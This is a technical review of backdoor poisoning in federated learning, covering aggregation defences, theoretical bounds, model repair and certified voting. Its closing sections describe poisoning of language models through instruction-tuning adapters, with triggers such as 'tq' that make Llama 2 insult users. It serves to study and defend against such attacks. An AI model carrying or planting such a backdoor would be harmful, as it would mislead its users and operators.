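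Krum's guarantee requires n ≥ 2f + 3, where n is the number of participants and f the number of malicious ones, so tolerating one malicious participant takes at least five in total. *SpectralKrum* (2025) points out that the guarantee also assumes honest updates lie close together, which they don't when participants' data differ. If honest updates form several clusters, the geometric median may lie between them, in a direction that suits none of the participants.

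### Reversing changes that lack support

Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020), in *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, keep the average but let participants vote on its direction. For each parameter i, the server adds up the signs of the changes, which are +1, 0 or −1, and compares the total with a threshold θ:

ηᵢ = η if |Σₖ sign(Δₖ,ᵢ)| ≥ θ, and ηᵢ = −η otherwise

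If neither direction gets enough votes, the server moves the parameter the opposite way from the average. The idea is that a backdoor depends on parameters that only the attackers want to change, so reversing those changes removes it.

In tests on evenly distributed clothing pictures, the backdoor worked 100% of the time with plain averaging or the median and 0% with the robust learning rate, while overall accuracy fell only from 93.4% to 92.9%. On CIFAR-10, where four of 40 participants were malicious, backdoor success fell from 88.6% to 9.0%. Ozdayi and colleagues found that the rule slows training and suggested switching it on only near the end or when the server detects signs of an attack.

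The voting causes the slowdown. Suppose ten participants' honest updates have no common direction for some parameter, so each sign is effectively a coin toss. With θ = 4, the server reverses the averaged update for that parameter unless at least seven signs agree, which has only a 34% chance of happening. Honest updates often resemble this late in training, although the averages that the server then reverses tend to be small.

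### What happens to a rare class

The table applies these rules to a single parameter for which ten participants send either 0 or 1. The clipping bound is 0.5, the trimmed mean removes one value from each end, and the voting threshold is 4. The mixing row refers to a repair explained below.

| Rule | Two participants send 1 | One participant sends 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Norm clipping | 0.1 | 0.05 |
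| Trimmed mean | 0.125 | 0 |
| Median, geometric median or Krum | 0 | 0 |
| Mixing, then median | 0.11 | 0 |
| Robust learning rate | −0.2 | −0.1 |

The robust learning rate harms the rare class most, because the server moves the model away from what the honest participants with that class have learned. Trimming the highest and lowest values does better, since it removes a lone attacker's contribution completely but keeps part of the contribution from two honest participants who hold the class. If only one hospital treats the disease, trimming removes its contribution too.

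Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, measured this loss with no attacker. They divided handwritten digits among 20 participants and made each successive digit rarer. When participants held differing data, plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9%, the geometric median 82.6% and the median 80.4%. The lower scores correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits. When the same data were evenly mixed, every rule scored about 98% or more.

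Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing as a remedy. It divides the updates into small random groups, averages each group and applies the robust rule to the averages. Bucketing in pairs raised the median's accuracy to 95.6% and the geometric median's to 97.3%. However, if one participant in ten is malicious, one pair in five is contaminated. Bucketing also would not help in the simple example above, because at most two of the five pairs could include a holder of the rare class, and the median would still be 0.

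*Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) instead replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before applying a robust rule. With f = 1, each participant that sent 0 now has the average of eight zeros and a one, or 1/9 ≈ 0.11. The two with the rare class have 2/9 ≈ 0.22, so the median is 0.11, about half of what plain averaging would give. If only one participant sends 1, the nine others have nine zeros to average, and the median is 0. Mixing can therefore preserve some of what two hospitals contribute, but it still removes a single hospital's unusual update as it would a lone attacker's.

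Some of these drawbacks arise in every round, even without an attack. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) notes that the geometric median and a history-based form of clipping always reduce the weight of unusual honest participants, and that Krum discards the same number of participants whether or not any are malicious. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that severe differences between participants' data can substantially lower the accuracy of models trained with robust rules.

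### The rules under attack

Dao and colleagues tested these rules in BackFed. A typical CIFAR-10 round had ten participants, about one of them malicious. The first three columns of figures are for repeated data poisoning with a fixed patch. In the one-round attack, all the malicious participants sent enlarged updates in the same round. The last column gives main-task accuracy on FEMNIST for models trained from scratch with each rule and no attackers. All the other columns are for CIFAR-10.

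| Rule | Success at the end | Highest success | Lifespan in rounds | Success of one-round attack | Accuracy without attack (FEMNIST) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 70.5% | 263 | 99.4% | 74.8% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 59.4% | 127 | 0.0% | 73.3% |
| Median | 59.5% | 90.9% | 6 | 49.8% | 54.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6% | 94.6% | 20 | 0.8% | 70.8% |
| Geometric median | 81.0% | 95.9% | 70 | 23.3% | 68.9% |
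| Krum | 5.1% | 20.2% | 0 | 75.8% | 68.2% |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3% | 100.0% | 97 | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 99.6% | 30 | 100.0% | 10.2% |

Clipping and the trimmed mean almost completely stopped the enlarged updates but did little or nothing against repeated poisoning. Dao and colleagues explain that data poisoning produces updates that differ only subtly from the shared model, so there are no extreme values for these rules to limit.

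The patch was more successful under the trimmed mean (82.6%) than under plain averaging (58.2%), but the difference may be due to the server learning rate. Dao and colleagues set this rate to 0.1 only "in defenses that involve a server learning rate", so the methods may not all have used the same one. As noted earlier, a higher rate strengthens a backdoor during the attack but makes it fade sooner afterwards. Plain averaging and clipping had lower peaks and longer lifespans than the trimmed mean, the median, the geometric median and FoolsGold, as one would expect if plain averaging and clipping used a rate of 0.1 and the others used a higher one.

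Multi-Krum's 83% detection rate on the same task also suggests that the server rates differed, because it means most poisoned updates were unusually far from the others. The geometric median gives distant updates less weight than plain averaging does, so it should have weakened the attack. A higher server rate would explain why the attack became stronger instead.

The FEMNIST results fit this account less well. Under the geometric median, the fixed patch reached 99.4% and lasted 156 rounds, compared with 48 under plain averaging. Running plain averaging at both rates would settle the question. Until then, the table is weak evidence that trimming or the geometric median helps an attacker.

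Krum's low figure is more reliable, because a higher server rate would have favoured the attacker, and plain averaging appears to have used the lower rate. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports a similar result with four participants. The backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time with plain averaging, 49.8% with the median or trimmed mean, and 6.4% with Krum. The median and trimmed mean are identical in this case because removing the highest and lowest of four values leaves the middle two, whose average is the median. Krum's formal guarantee does not cover even one bad participant out of four, so its success in this test is evidence about only one attack.

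Krum's 75.8% in the one-round attack is weak evidence of how it handles a lone participant. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to one another, which gave them low scores. A single enlarged update has no similar updates close to it. If nine honest updates are each about 1 apart and the enlarged one is 10 away from all of them, its score over seven neighbours is about 700, compared with about 7 for an honest update, so Krum should reject it easily.

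The A3FL results in *DOPA* suggest that a lone attacker that sends an ordinary-sized update may do better against Krum when participants' data differ more than they do in BackFed.

The robust learning rate kept the attack's average success rate low, but the success rate still reached 100% at some point. On FEMNIST, a model trained with this rule and without an attack had an accuracy of only 27.9%. A damaged model that gives nearly every image the attacker's label would have an attack success rate of 100% without responding to the trigger. It is unclear whether that happened on CIFAR-10, but a low average success rate is of little value if the rule damages the model this badly.

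The trigger can affect an attack's success more than the rule for combining updates does. The next table shows success at the end of repeated attacks with other triggers, and with the fixed patch on FEMNIST.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, rare inputs | CIFAR-10, A3FL | CIFAR-10, IBA | FEMNIST, fixed patch | FEMNIST, rare inputs | FEMNIST, IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% | 65.2% | 91.6% | 97.6% |
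| Norm clipping | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 66.9% | 93.8% | 98.0% |
| Median | 50.7% | 98.9% | 100.0% | 26.4% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 57.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 85.6% | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| Geometric median | 54.0% | 99.4% | 100.0% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 99.5% |
| Krum | 32.5% | 31.9% | 100.0% | 0.2% | 96.5% | 100.0% |
| Robust learning rate | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 73.9% |
| FoolsGold | 14.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 99.8% |

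On FEMNIST, Krum stopped the fixed-patch backdoor almost completely but let the rare-input backdoor through 96.5% of the time. Multi-Krum caught only 2.1% of the rare-input updates there, fewer than random exclusion would have, so these updates evidently lay close to the honest ones. Krum adopted such updates without averaging them with honest ones.

### Triggers that work before any poisoning

Changing how updates are combined is unlikely to stop an optimised trigger that already works on a clean model. Suppose a picture of a truck scores 5 for "truck" and 1 for "bird", and the attacker finds a faint pattern that raises the "bird" score by 3 and lowers the "truck" score by 2. With the pattern added, the picture scores 4 for "bird" and 3 for "truck", so the model misclassifies it even though none of the updates were malicious.

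The pattern imitates features that the model has correctly learned to associate with the chosen class. Dao and colleagues suggest that this is why optimised triggers already worked up to 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 before the attack began. A3FL was less effective on FEMNIST. They attribute this to the dataset's small grey images, which leave less room for such a pattern.

Software errors can also make an attack appear stronger than it is. Dao and colleagues found that the published A3FL code allowed pixel values from −2 to 2, although valid values ran from 0 to 1. The trigger could therefore be stronger than any real image could contain, and the attack became much weaker once they corrected the error.

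### How much disagreement a rule can tolerate

Theorists have asked how well any rule could do when honest participants disagree. They measure the disagreement through gradients. Let Lᵢ(θ) be the average error of a model with parameters θ on participant i's data, let H be the set of honest participants, and let L_H be the average of their errors. The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the direction in which the error rises fastest. The data satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for every θ,

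(1/|H|) · Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(θ) − ∇L_H(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L_H(θ)‖², summed over i in H

The left side is the variance of the honest gradients. G limits how much honest participants can disagree at the best shared model, where ∇L_H is zero, and B limits how much more they can disagree elsewhere. If eight honest gradients are 0 and two are 1, their average is 0.2 and their variance is (8 · 0.04 + 2 · 0.64) / 10 = 0.16.

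*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) proved that when participants' data are identically distributed, the error of training with the trimmed mean shrinks as each participant collects more examples. If the data come from different distributions, the participants' gradients still differ however many examples each one has.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this into a lower bound using two situations that a server cannot tell apart. Suppose the model has one parameter x, nine of ten participants have the error x²/2, and the tenth reports x²/2 − 3.16x.

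- If the tenth is honest, the average error is x²/2 − 0.316x, and the best value is x = 0.316.
- If the tenth is an attacker pretending to have that error, only the other nine count, and the best value is x = 0.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must choose the same x. The safest choice is 0.158, halfway between the two correct values. It is off by 0.158 in either case, which adds 0.158²/2 = 0.0125 to the error.

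In general, if a fraction δ of participants are bad, this construction gives an extra error of at least

δ · G² / (8μ)

where μ is the curvature of the error, and a larger μ means that the error rises more steeply away from its minimum. The published proof gives δG²/(4μ), but the functions in it yield half that amount, as the example confirms with δ = 0.1 and G = μ = 1. The companion bound on the squared gradient, δG²/4, is correct as published. For one bad participant in ten, the two bounds are G²/(80μ) and G²/40.

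Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, extended the analysis to B. For f bad participants out of n, they proved that no algorithm can guarantee any limit on the error unless

f/n < 1 / (2 + B²)

and that, below this share, the guaranteed error can be no smaller than

[1 / (8μ)] · [f / (n − (2 + B²) · f)] · G²

If one participant in ten is bad, the condition becomes 2 + B² < 10, so B² must be below 8. With B = 0, the middle factor is 1 / (10 − 2) = 1/8, and the lowest possible error is G²/(64μ). This is slightly stricter than the bound of Karimireddy and colleagues. The table gives the same calculation for other groups.

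| Bad participants | B² must be below | Least error if B = 0 | Least error if B² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 3 | G²/(24μ) | G²/(8μ) |
| 1 of 10 | 8 | G²/(64μ) | G²/(48μ) |
| 1 of 100 | 98 | G²/(784μ) | G²/(768μ) |

A small group of hospitals is therefore much more sensitive to differences in its data than a large pool of phones. Raising B² from 0 to 2 triples the unavoidable error for the five hospitals but barely changes it for the pool of 100 phones.

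These formulas assume a strongly convex error, roughly a bowl with a single lowest point, which neural networks do not have. For other smooth functions, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues bound the squared gradient instead, and the bound is G²/32 when one participant in ten is malicious and B = 0. The analysis also assumes that every participant sends one gradient at every step, rather than the result of several passes through its data.

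The experiments suggest that the tolerable share of bad participants falls when data differ. Ten honest participants each held a single digit, and between one and nine bad participants sent reversed gradients. All four robust rules failed once more than a quarter of the participants were bad, although the older theory allowed up to half. One bad participant among eleven was within the tolerable range.

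Karimireddy and colleagues also identify a way to avoid the lower bound. If the model is large enough to fit all the honest participants' data at once, every honest participant's gradient is zero at the best shared model, so G can be 0 and the unavoidable error disappears. This is less reassuring for backdoors, because a model that large may also fit the attacker's examples.

### Why low average error does not exclude a backdoor

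All these results concern L_H, the average error on honest participants' data. If none of those data contain the attacker's patch, a model that labels every patched image "bird" can have the same L_H as a clean one, so even a guarantee of zero extra error would not rule out the backdoor.

Natural triggers occur in honest data, but usually too rarely to affect the average error much. If one input in 10,000 shows a green car, and misclassifying it adds 5 to its error, the average error rises by 0.0005. With G²/μ = 1, the best possible guarantee for one bad participant in ten allows an extra error of 1/64 ≈ 0.016, about thirty times as much. Karimireddy and colleagues state that their focus is the model's overall accuracy, "not on any subproblem". Ruling out a backdoor requires a guarantee about the triggered inputs themselves, which certificates are meant to provide.

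The lower bounds show that some attack can increase the average error for some set of participants. That increase might come from a general loss of accuracy with no trigger, so the bounds don't show that a backdoor must succeed either.

*Fixing by Mixing* illustrates how far the two goals can diverge. It rates each rule by a coefficient κ, which limits the squared distance between the rule's result and the honest average:

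‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates)

No rule can have a κ below f / (n − 2f), which is 0.125 for one bad participant in ten. Ignoring constant factors, the trimmed mean has a κ of 0.14, Krum 1.13, and the median and geometric median 1.27. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) gave the first such guarantee for Multi-Krum and showed that Multi-Krum's bounds are never worse than Krum's.

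By κ, the trimmed mean is close to ideal and Krum is about eight times worse, yet in BackFed the fixed patch succeeded 82.6% of the time against the trimmed mean and 5.1% against Krum. The server's learning rate may account for part of that gap, but κ measures only how far the result is from the honest average, and a small shift in the right direction can be enough for a backdoor. Krum's result is a single participant's update, so it can be far from the average, but if that participant is honest, it contains nothing from the attacker.

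## Filtering data, repairing the model and proving limits on harm

One participant's poisoned training examples put a backdoor in the parameters of the finished model. A defender can act on the examples or the parameters without knowing who sent the poisoned update, but these defences have other requirements, such as clean data, participants who run extra software honestly, or many times the usual computation.

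### Cleaning the data before training

In *FL-PBM*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) have each participant clean its own images before training, one label at a time.

1. It adds the same harmless mark to every image, to help irregular images stand out, and removes it after the sorting.
2. It reduces each image to a few numbers that capture how the images vary most.
3. It sorts the images into two groups on the basis of these numbers and treats the smaller group as suspicious.
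4. If the groups are far enough apart, it deletes the smaller one.
5. In the remaining images that most resemble the deleted ones, it blurs the area where the trigger seems to be.

The test in step 4 scores each image as (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to its own group and b is its average distance to the other group. The average score must exceed 0.9, a strict threshold that requires images to be about ten times as far from the other group as from their own. This should protect most honest variation in the data, such as scans from two different machines.

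Wehbi and colleagues tested the method on traffic signs, with 30% of the participants in each round malicious. When participants held only some of the ten classes, the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time under plain averaging and almost never with the filter. Main-task accuracy with the filter was 86–90%, compared with 93–97% when the data was evenly distributed.

A malicious participant has no reason to run such a filter. Wehbi and colleagues therefore place it in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the device whose code the owner cannot alter. But unless training also happens there, an attacker can filter one copy of the data and train on an unfiltered one. The filter makes more sense for a hospital that wants to find tampering in its own records.

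Label skew can cause the filter to delete honest examples, because the filter treats the larger group as clean. At α = 0.1, for example, a participant may hold only three pictures of birds. If someone adds 20 patched pictures of cats labelled "bird", the filter may delete the genuine birds. If there are no genuine birds, the filter has nothing to compare the patched cats with.

### Training against a reconstructed trigger

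Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FedBAP*, leave the poisoned examples in place and have participants train the model to ignore the trigger. Nobody knows what the trigger looks like, so each participant searches for one. A candidate consists of a mask M, with a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel, and a pattern Δx. Pasting it onto an image x gives

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · Δx

For each possible target label y, the participant looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

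error(x′, y) + λ · ‖M‖

The first term is small when the model predicts y, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. In a backdoored model, a much smaller mask should be enough to produce the attacker's label than any other label. Each participant keeps its smallest mask that works at least 90% of the time. The server averages these masks and keeps the pixels whose average is at least 0.5.

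Each participant then fills the mask with a pattern that strongly changes the model's internal features, pastes it onto its own images and trains on them with their correct labels. The server increases the weight of this extra training as its effect weakens.

On CIFAR-10, with ten malicious participants among 100, the method cut attack success from 97.9% to 1.6% for a fixed patch and from 100% to 2.4% for A3FL's optimised patch. Training on patched images, unlike a new rule for combining updates, can make the model harder for an optimised trigger to fool. Yan and colleagues describe every component as essential, but a random pattern worked almost as well as the optimised one, with 2.3% attack success. Without the increasing weight, however, attack success was 97.3%.

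The method requires a lot of computation. With ten classes, the search takes 1,000 passes through each participant's data, and fitting the pattern takes another 100. After that, participants make ten passes per round in addition to the usual two. This additional training may explain why main-task accuracy rose from 85.8% to 90.0%.

The published algorithm also assigns the extra training to every participant in the round, including attackers. If the experiments followed it, the attackers helped to remove their own backdoor. A hospital with tampered records would also help, but an attacker who controls the software would not.

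Yan and colleagues report low attack success at all three levels of skew they tried, but the most skewed level was only 0.5 on their scale. More extreme skew could make the search fail. For a participant with only pictures of birds, an empty mask already produces "bird" every time. If most participants hold a single class, the averaged mask will also be empty, leaving nothing to train against.

### Retraining updates and spacing out turns

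Zawad and colleagues tried several countermeasures at the server. In one, the server retrains each participant's model on a small balanced dataset before averaging. In another, a participant must wait a minimum number of rounds between turns. The table shows attack success rates.

| Data | No retraining | With retraining | Turns 10 rounds apart | 20 rounds apart | 50 rounds apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
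| CIFAR-10 | 76% | 26% | 83% | 23% | 11% |
| FEMNIST | 96% | 21% | 87% | 16% | 14% |
| Tweets | 100% | 36% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

The dataset described as small was a tenth the size of the whole training set. For CIFAR-10, that was 5,000 images, 20 times as many as the average participant had. The server must also see each participant's model, which conflicts with secure aggregation. If the server's data include no examples of a disease that only one hospital treats, retraining may weaken what that hospital's model has learned about it.

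Spacing out participants' turns is meant to give honest training more time to weaken the backdoor between poisoned updates. However, the reported settings are inconsistent. With 200 participants and 20 rounds between turns, a server can draw only ten participants per round on average, but the CIFAR-10 experiments drew 20. The tweet experiments lasted only ten rounds, so even the shortest gap limited each participant to one turn. Something else must have changed between the columns, and it may account for part of the drop.

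Spacing may not help at all if the pool stays the same size. In the earlier toy model, with 2% forgetting per round, one attacker among 100 participants reached a peak strength of 0.38 by taking part every ten rounds. If everyone must wait 20 rounds, the server can draw only five participants at a time, so each update has twice the weight. The peak becomes

0.2 / (1 − 0.8 · 0.98²⁰) ≈ 0.43

If the pool doubles to 200, the server can still draw ten, and the peak falls to 0.25. Spacing therefore needs a large pool, so five hospitals that all join every round cannot use spacing.

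The third countermeasure, misleading attackers about the overall mixture of classes, works only if they design their data around what the server discloses. An attacker who tampers with existing hospital records doesn't need that information.

### Repairing a finished model

Neural Cleanse (2019) introduced the mask search that Yan and colleagues adapted. It finds the smallest trigger that works for each label and flags any label whose trigger is unusually small. If the smallest trigger changes about 60 pixels for each of nine labels but only 20 for "bird", then "bird" is probably the attacker's label. In the repair that *FedTracker* (2022) describes, the defender then retrains the model on images that carry the reconstructed trigger and their correct labels.

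Pruning removes parts of the network that are rarely active on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor relies on them. Lian and colleagues removed the least active channels until main-task accuracy fell by more than a point, then trained the model further. They compared this with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 models that four attackers had poisoned, giving each method 100 clean images. The table shows attack success for ResNet-18, one of the two networks they tested.

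| Trigger | Before repair | After pruning | After Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact, whole | 87.0% | 85.6% | 20.9% |
| Compact, one piece per attacker | 86.4% | 85.9% | 11.7% |
| In the four corners, whole | 85.7% | 85.9% | 35.4% |
| In the four corners, one piece per attacker | 92.7% | 92.3% | 58.4% |

Pruning and further training on the clean images alone each had almost no effect on the backdoor. Pruning and Neural Cleanse each lowered main-task accuracy by between five and eight percentage points. The clean set had only 100 images, which may explain these results, and a larger set might work better.

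Backdoors with widely spaced pieces were harder to repair. In the corner layout, the divided trigger kept more of its success than the whole one in every repetition, by 13.0 to 47.7 points. A lone attacker can't divide a trigger among accomplices but can put a whole one in the corners, which left 35.4% success instead of 20.9%. Lian and colleagues don't know why; the corner layout changes both the distance between the pieces and their position in the image.

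Neural Cleanse can also miss a backdoor. *Sniper Backdoor* (2022) tested it against an attack aimed at a single participant's model, and Neural Cleanse did not flag the attacker's label in any setting. In *FedTracker*, the "backdoor" was a watermark that used noise images as triggers and let owners prove a model was theirs. It still worked about 70% of the time after the repair. The paper suggests that a search based on natural images is poorly suited to finding noise triggers. A natural trigger such as a car's green paint is probably hard to find too, because it has no fixed place in the image.

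When participants have different data, it is harder to decide who should repair the model. The server needs clean examples of every class to do this. A participant can repair its own copy, but if it has only pictures of cats, retraining on those pictures with the trigger patch added, still labelled "cat", may teach the model to answer "cat" more often.

### A certificate from clipping and noise

None of these methods guarantees that the backdoor is gone. *CRFL* (2021) provides a certificate, which is a proof that certain attacks cannot change the model's answer to a given input. As *FedGraM* (2025) describes CRFL, in every round the server averages the updates as usual, clips the resulting model to a maximum length ρ and adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter. To classify an input, the server makes many noisy copies of the final model and takes a majority vote. The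 server needs only the average of the updates, so CRFL is compatible with secure aggregation.

A simplified version of the argument shows why clipping and noise lead to a guarantee.

1. Suppose that in one round the poisoned examples move the averaged model by a distance s. The noise blurs the clean and poisoned models into two overlapping clouds. The total variation distance between them is at most d = 2Φ(s / 2σ) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.
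2. In each later honest round, clipping keeps any two models within 2ρ of each other, and fresh noise blurs them again. This multiplies d by at most 2Φ(ρ / σ) − 1, which is below 1.
3. If the noisy copies give the leading label with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, the attack cannot change the answer as long as p₁ − p₂ > 2d.

For example, if s = 0.5σ and ρ = σ, then d is 0.197 immediately after the attack and at most 0.135 one honest round later. The certificate covers an input with p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3 only when d is below 0.15, so it doesn't cover this input at first but does after that round.

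Real models cannot tolerate that much noise. The image model of Bagdasaryan and colleagues has 2.7 million parameters, so with ρ = σ the noise vector would be about 1,600 times as long as the model's parameter vector. At ρ = 3σ it would still be about 550 times as long, and the factor in step 2 would be 0.997, so honest rounds would hardly strengthen the guarantee. In practice, the certificate depends on s being small compared with the noise.

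*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) explains that the proof gives each test input a radius, and the guarantee holds only if the attacker's changes to the training examples are smaller than that radius. A five-by-five patch on a colour image alters 75 values, so if each can change by up to 1, the patch can have a magnitude of √75 ≈ 8.7. The same paper tested CRFL against a stronger attack, and the noise needed to stop the attack in most rounds reduced main-task accuracy by nearly half.

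Skewed data probably weaken the certificate most for rare classes. If few participants have examples of a class, the model will tend to predict it with lower confidence, and the gap between p₁ and p₂ will be smaller.

### Outvoting the attacker

Another kind of proof makes no assumption about what the attacker does. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) divides the participants into groups, trains a separate model in each group and has the models vote on every input. Each participant belongs to only one group, so an attacker who completely controls that group's model still controls only one vote.

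Suppose 100 participants form 20 groups, each of which trains one model. Without an attack, twelve models correctly classify a handwritten digit as a 7, six classify it as a 1 and two as a 9. At worst, a single attacker turns one vote for 7 into a vote for 1, which makes the count 11 to 7 and leaves the answer at 7. Two attackers can make it 10 to 8. Three can make it 9 to 9, and if ties go to the lower digit, the answer becomes 1.

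Each attacker can therefore reduce the lead by two votes. For m attackers, the answer is safe if

votes for the correct label − votes for the runner-up − t ≥ 2m

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. In the example, 12 − 6 − 1 = 5, which is enough for two attackers but not for three. Certified accuracy for m attackers is the share of test inputs that satisfy this condition.

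In an earlier version, *Provably Secure Federated Learning against Malicious Clients* (2021), the groups are random subsets that can overlap. If each subset has ten of 100 participants, one attacker belongs to a tenth of them, so the top label must lead by more than 20% of the votes to be safe from that attacker. There are about 17 trillion such subsets, so in practice the vote shares have to be estimated from a sample.

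### Groups with varied data

Voting works poorly if many of the models were trained without examples of the class being predicted. *CARVY-FL* tested this with 100 participants of five types, each type holding two of the ten digits. A random group of five has a 32% chance of containing nobody with sevens, so about six of the 20 models would be trained without any.

CARVY-FL instead spreads participants with similar data across the groups. Each participant first trains for one pass and sends its update, and the server clusters these updates to infer whose data is similar. The server then builds each group from one member of each cluster. The table shows the largest number of attackers at which certified accuracy stayed above each level when each participant had 50 digit images.

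| Certified accuracy above | Random groups (FLCert) | Varied groups (CARVY-FL) |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Nine attackers is close to the limit for 20 votes, since ten could turn a unanimous vote into a tie. Without attackers, the two methods were almost equally accurate, at 90.2% and 89.7%. Grouping participants with similar data gave only 26.7% accuracy, because each model could then recognize only two digits. On images of clothing, varied groups again tolerated about twice as many attackers as random groups did, although the server identified the clusters incorrectly in a few runs.

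A single shared model has a certified accuracy of almost zero against even one attacker, but this follows from the definition, since one model has only one vote. The measured attacks are better evidence of the danger. When attackers enlarged their updates, one to three of them raised the attack success rate against a single model to nearly 100%.

The paper tested only data in which the types have no classes in common, so it is unclear how much varied grouping helps when the skew is milder. Unlike random grouping, varied grouping also lets an attacker influence which cluster it joins by manipulating its first update. This could change the membership of other groups, but the vote count assumes that an attacker affects only its own group.

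*CARVY-FL* counted votes on ordinary test images, so its certification figures don't directly cover images with a patch. An optimised trigger that fools clean models could make the wrong label win the vote even without a malicious participant.

This protection would have the greatest drawbacks for small groups of institutions. To guarantee that one attacker could not change an answer, five hospitals would need at least three separate models, each trained by only one or two of them, and all three models would usually have to give the same answer. If only one hospital treats a rare disease, only one model learns to recognise it, and the other two can outvote that model.

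## One poisoned source in the training of language models

Few organisations could afford to train 20 separate language models and combine their outputs by vote. Those that want to combine their text usually train a single model, in one of two ways. In federated fine-tuning, each organisation trains an existing model further on its own text and sends back only the changes to a few added parameters. In pooled training, a single developer trains the model on everyone's text together. Large language models usually begin with pooled training on text from the web, so anyone who publishes a page can be a source.

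### Averaging updates and mixing text

Suppose ten hospitals contribute equal amounts of text, and one hospital's text contains poisoned examples. In federated fine-tuning, that hospital trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and its update then has a weight of one tenth in the average. If 90 more hospitals join, its weight falls to one hundredth.

In pooled training, the developer shuffles all the text and takes one training step per batch of documents. In a batch of 200, a poisoned document supplies 1/200 of the step. If training uses every document once, 250 poisoned documents supply the equivalent of 250/200 = 1.25 steps, whether the collection holds a million documents or a billion. Adding ninety hospitals makes training longer but doesn't reduce what those 250 documents contribute. The extra steps can still weaken the backdoor, but mainly if their text contradicts it.

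The contrast depends on the length of training. If a federated system ran ten times as many rounds when ten times as many hospitals joined, the poisoned hospital's total contribution would also stay the same, though it would arrive in smaller pieces. Federated systems have no particular reason to increase the number of rounds in proportion to the number of hospitals.

### Low-rank adapters

A model with 7 billion parameters is expensive to send back and forth every round. Most federated systems for language models therefore use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which replaces a table of parameters W₀ with

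W₀ + s · B · A

W₀ and the scaling factor s stay fixed. The participants train only B and A, two narrow tables that together form the adapter. If W₀ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. With a rank of 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they hold 8,000. Llama 2 has 6.7 billion parameters in *FedGraph*, and its adapters had 16.8 million, or about 0.25% as many.

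Simple averaging of adapters averages the B tables and the A tables separately, which can dilute a lone participant's changes more than its share of the average suggests. Suppose each table is a single number, the backdoor requires B = 1 and A = 1, and nine honest participants leave both at 0. Both averages are 0.1, so their product is 0.01, whereas averaging the participants' products would give 0.1. In practice, all participants start with the same random values in A, so only the part of the backdoor that requires changes to both tables shrinks this much.

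### One participant among ten

Participants mostly use adapters for instruction tuning, in which a model learns from pairs of requests and good answers. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026) studied a case close to that of the hospital with tampered records, since all the participants follow the protocol. Ten participants trained adapters for the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 on trivia questions for 100 rounds. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or a rare string such as "tq".

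The backdoor worked 93–99.5% of the time when 10% of every participant's data was poisoned. It worked less than 1% of the time when only one participant had poisoned data, and more than 60% of the time when four did.

In these tests, the total amount of poison rises with the number of affected participants. If the 10% refers to each affected participant's own data, as the description suggests, poison makes up 1% of all the data with one affected participant and 4% with four. But the backdoor also worked more than 70% of the time when 2% of each of the ten participants' data was poisoned. So 2% spread over everyone did about as well as 4% concentrated at four participants. One likely reason is that local training soon fits the poisoned examples, and additional ones then add little to that participant's update.

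*FedGraph* tested deliberate attackers, who poisoned half of their data, enlarged their updates by 20%, and trained Llama 2 to insult the user when a trigger appeared. The table averages *FedGraph*'s results over five kinds of trigger, with ten participants in every round. The last two columns describe *FedGraph*'s own detector.

| Malicious participants | Attack success, plain averaging | Poisoned updates caught | Honest updates excluded |
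|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 32% | 12% |
| 2 | 16% | 85% | 7% |
| 3 | 38% | 65% | 6% |
| 4 | 68% | 96% | 2% |

The lone attacker's 10% success rate is an average over five triggers, and their results varied widely. A trigger of three words scattered through the request worked 37% of the time, a single invented word worked 13% of the time, and the other three triggers never worked. Training seems to have lasted only ten rounds, so a longer run might have raised the attacker's success rate.

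The detector links participants whose updates have a cosine similarity above 0.8, then clusters them by their position in the resulting network. It relies on attackers resembling one another, so it caught only about a third of a lone attacker's updates. FoolsGold has the same weakness.

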